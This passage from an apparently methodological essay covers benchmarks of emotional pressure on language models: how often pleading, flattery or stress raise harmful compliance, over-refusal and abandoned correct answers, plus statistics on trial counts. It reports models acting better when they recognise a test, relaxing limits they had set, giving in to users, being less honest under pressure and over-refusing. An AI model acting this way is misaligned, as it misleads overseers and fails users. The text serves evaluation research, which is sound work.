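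Simulated users can respond to the model, unlike fixed conversation histories, but they may not behave like distressed people. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for the reverse case of models manipulating users, warns that its simulated users may not show the unpredictable emotions, irrationality and resistance of real users.

### How many trials

A test should have a good chance of detecting an effect that exists. The usual standard is 80% power at 5% significance: an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two conditions, the number of independent trials needed in each is approximately

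*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For flattery in the Wharton trial, the rates were 19% and 26%, which gives 7.84 × 0.346 / 0.0049, or about 550 trials.

| Comparison | Control | Emotional or persuasive | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, average of seven principles | 35% | 51% | about 150 |
| Flattery | 19% | 26% | about 550 |
| Stressful text, average of ten models | 1.58% | 2.61% | about 3,000 |
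| Stressful text, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19% | 0.42% | about 9,000 |

The last row helps explain why Kuznetsov and colleagues couldn't tell whether stress affected Claude Haiku, which they tested 1,040 times with neutral text. By the same formula, the 128 harmless requests in Miao and colleagues' trial were more than enough to detect the 17-point rise in Qwen's over-refusal rate, but detecting Llama's 3-point rise would require about 20 times as many.

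These numbers assume that every trial is independent, which isn't true when the same request appears many times. Suppose a researcher gets 3,000 trials by asking 100 requests 30 times each. In the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, the question accounted for 51% of the variation in whether an answer was right. If refusals behave similarly, the 3,000 trials estimate a model's refusal rate only as precisely as

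3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.51) = 190 independent trials

Using the same requests in both conditions recovers much of this loss, because comparing each request with itself cancels out its difficulty. The comparison doesn't remove variation in how emotion affects different requests. If pleading works on questions about medicines but not on questions about fraud, repeating the same 100 requests won't show how pleading would affect a different 100.

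Using few wordings causes the same problem. Suppose the average compliment raises compliance from 19% to 26%, but the effect varies between compliments with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting the 7-point average with 80% power requires a standard error of no more than 7 / 2.8 = 2.5 points. With *W* wordings and *n* trials per condition, this means

5² / *W* + 3,463 / *n* ≤ 2.5²

The first term is the uncertainty from the choice of wordings, and the second is the uncertainty from the trials.

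| Wordings | Trials per condition |
|---|---|
| 4 | No number is enough |
| 5 | about 2,800 |
| 8 | about 1,100 |
| 16 | about 740 |
| 32 | about 630 |

The true requirements are somewhat higher when there are few wordings, because the researcher also has to estimate how much they vary.

A test with four emotions, eight wordings of each, and 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests would need 12,800 answers to emotional prompts and 12,800 to matched neutral ones. The plain requests and versions with eight distractors would add 3,600, for a total of 29,200, about the size of the trial by Joshi and colleagues. Each emotion would have 1,600 answers to harmful requests per condition, enough to detect a 7-point effect in this example but not a 1-point one.

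### Averages, worst cases and rare requests

The average harmful compliance rate describes a single attempt, but a determined user can try again. At a rate of 1.58%, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 27% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Stressful text raises the rate to 2.61%, which raises that chance to 41%. A difference of about 1 percentage point per attempt therefore becomes 14 points over 20 attempts, though the real difference would be smaller if a model consistently refuses some requests.

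OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports worst-case results for automated attackers that adapt over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts. The same method would work for emotional pressure, with an attacker that can switch from pleading to anger or flattery.

Researchers should also report the most damaging wording, but only after retesting it on new requests. The worst of eight wordings will look worse than average partly by luck, just as the best of eleven EmotionPrompt sentences looked better partly by luck.

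An average over several models can hide differences between them. With no added text, Llama-3.1-8B gave 37 of the 94 harmful answers in the stress trial of ten models, and Phi-4 gave none.

The proportion of harmful to harmless requests also matters. Suppose 1% of a million messages from distressed users are harmful requests. A 1-point rise in harmful compliance would produce 100 more harmful answers, while a 5-point rise in over-refusal would leave 49,500 more harmless requests unanswered. The harmful answers could still matter more if some led to serious injury, so a test should report harmful compliance and over-refusal separately.

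### Judges and models that notice the test

Emotional text can also affect an LLM judge. Hiding that text from the judge, as Kuznetsov and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem, because a reply can still reveal the user's mood, and a judge that can't see the user's message may miss that someone was in danger. One judge could score the substance without the emotional text while another scores the whole exchange for care and safety. People should check a sample from every condition, including answers that the judges didn't flag.

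In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models playing the user were also biased. In their benchmark, a simulated user updates its own anger and trust ratings after each reply, and these ratings determine the score. When Qwen3-Max played the user, its ratings placed it third of 15 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tenth. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user, its ratings placed it second and Qwen3-Max eleventh. With these self-ratings removed, the two rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.93). They also agreed fairly well with more than 4,000 human comparisons, at 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

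A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal state largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is reliable in other settings.

If a model suspects a test equally often in every condition, comparisons between conditions may still be valid. But a theatrical plea probably looks more artificial than a plain question, which would make emotional pressure seem less effective than it is. Researchers can use messages that real people wrote and report how often the model's reasoning mentions a test in each condition, though this count will miss any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

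Developers may want models to recognise persuasion, which is different from recognising a test. But models spot crude flattery most easily, so a test that uses nothing subtler will overstate their resistance.

### Existing tests

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested whether six models would abandon correct answers to 1,236 yes-or-no questions over four rounds of persuasion. The persuasion took four forms: repetition, logical argument, claims of credibility and emotional appeals. After each round, the team asked the question again in a separate check that was not added to the conversation. The test can therefore catch a model that says it rejects the argument but changes its answer.

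GPT-4o mini resisted on 84.0% of the general factual questions but only 42.9% of the medical ones. Llama 3.2-3B resisted on 4.3% and 1.5%, respectively. Both are older models. The main results average the four forms of persuasion, so they don't show the separate effect of emotion. The test also uses persuasion only in support of false claims, so a model that ignored every argument would get a perfect score. It should include cases in which the model is wrong and an upset user corrects it.

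*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) also tests resistance to false beliefs. It gives a model a false belief and a set of persuasion techniques, and has it write one natural message that uses all the techniques. Mixing techniques is realistic but makes it hard to tell which one worked. A message stating the same belief without any of the techniques would be an easy control to add.

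EIBench tests a different skill, staying firm but warm when a user applies pressure. Each of its 64 Defense scenes is scored from −100 to +100 based on the user's final state, where 0 means no change. Half the score comes from the user's anger and half from their trust. If anger starts at 80, the target is 30 and the conversation ends at 65, anger has fallen by 15 of the intended 50 points, so the anger score is +30.

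All 15 models scored below zero on Defense, from −2.4 for Qwen3-Max, which was rating itself, to −21.4 for Qwen3-8B. The simulated user therefore usually ended up angrier or less trusting, but the models didn't necessarily give in. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, some models held their position rigidly, and others wrote long, polite replies that didn't address the user's concern. A model that gave in might even score higher, because Defense doesn't separately measure whether the model kept its boundary, which a test of manipulation would need to do.

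Noever and Rosario, whose work Miao and colleagues cite, studied how models refuse requests and set boundaries when users express emotional attachment. The emotion is often part of the request. If a user asks a model to love them, removing the emotion would also remove the request, so there may be no unemotional version of the same request to use as a control. Such a benchmark can show whether a model sets a suitable limit, but not whether emotion weakens its limits on other subjects.

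The table compares two of these benchmarks with four of the trials. "Honesty" includes any measure of whether answers stay correct.

| Test | Control without emotion | Wordings | Harmful and harmless requests | Honesty | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuznetsov and colleagues | Yes | 5 stressful texts | Harmful only | No | No |
| Miao and colleagues | Yes | 48 | Both | No | No |
| Joshi and colleagues | Yes, and a distractor | Three intensities | Neither | Yes | No |
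| Meincke and colleagues | Yes | One per principle | Borderline harmful | No | Only for commitment |
| Huang and colleagues | Other kinds of appeal | New texts for each question | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | No | 64 Defense scenes | Neither | No | Yes |

None of the six meets every requirement. The trial by Miao and colleagues is the best starting point for testing refusals because it pairs its requests and includes harmless ones. It would need more requests, a separate honesty test and longer conversations.

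The companies' system cards cover more behaviours but don't isolate emotion as well. Anthropic tests harmful and harmless single messages in seven languages. For conversations, its policy experts specify a simulated user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes that user's messages. Reviewers found that Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which a single-message test would miss. But the published scores compare models, so they don't show whether a model answers a distressed user differently from a calm user who makes the same request.

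Some of these comparisons are also imprecise. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 scored 60% (±14 points) and Claude Opus 5 scored 69% (±9 points). If ±14 points is a 95% margin, it corresponds to about 50 independent conversations. Reliably telling a 60% model from a 69% one would take about 440 conversations with each.

Anthropic also reports that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, but the pressure came from requests in system prompts to state falsehoods, not from upset users.

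OpenAI's card reports both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, and includes difficult conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent. It also reports tests of emotional reliance among users under 18, on which GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests check whether a model encourages dependence, an important harm but not the same as giving in to a plea. OpenAI built them from especially hard cases, so the scores don't show how often failures occur in normal use.

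### Training models to respond less to emotion

Miao and colleagues point out that people often express strong emotion when they most need a substantive answer, such as in a medical emergency. Training that makes refusals less sensitive to distress would help these people, and it should also make pleading less useful to someone with harmful aims.

Training can increase resistance, but not in every model. Huang and colleagues trained models to recognise persuasion and keep their correct answers. After this training, GPT-4o mini resisted persuasion on 98.6% of questions, and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%. The Llama models stayed below 14%, even after training on their own failures. Asking models to state their confidence made them give in sooner.

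The main argument against this training is that a model could learn to ignore the information in an emotional message along with the pressure. A model that treats "I'm terrified" as a tactic might overlook someone in danger. It might also become harder to correct, since upset users are sometimes right about its mistakes.

Resistance could also make models unpleasant to deal with. Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which Anthropic describes as too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The two changes may have separate causes, but a developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed the second.

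Responding too strongly to emotion is also risky. In some conversations about self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, which Anthropic considers undesirable even in replies that discourage it. Before launch, the company added a product instruction telling the model not to describe self-harm as effective. With all the product instructions in place, 94% of conversations were appropriate, compared with 60% without them. Instructions can therefore help without making the model less responsive to emotion in general, but developers who build on the model without them don't get the benefit.

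To teach models to handle emotion better, Zhu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B when the simulated user became calmer or more trusting. Its Defense score rose from −21.4 to +0.2. Its scores in science, coding and following instructions hardly changed, and its score on a hard mathematics test fell from 70.0% to 67.9%. None of these tests would show whether the model had learned to calm users by giving in. A safer reward would also require the model to keep its boundary.

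Researchers should therefore measure how well a model responds to users' emotions before and after any training to resist manipulation. *AttuneBench* (2026) could help, because it uses conversations in which real people recorded their reactions at each turn. It tests how well models infer a user's emotional state and choose responses that people prefer.

The tenant example suggests two more measures: how often the decision changes when only the feeling differs, and how often it changes when the facts call for a different decision. Suppose model A changes its decision 2% of the time when only the feeling differs and 60% of the time when the facts call for it, while model B's rates are 5% and 95%. Model A resists pressure slightly better but misses many emergencies. Most users would be better off with model B, unless the extra 3% included answers that could get someone killed.
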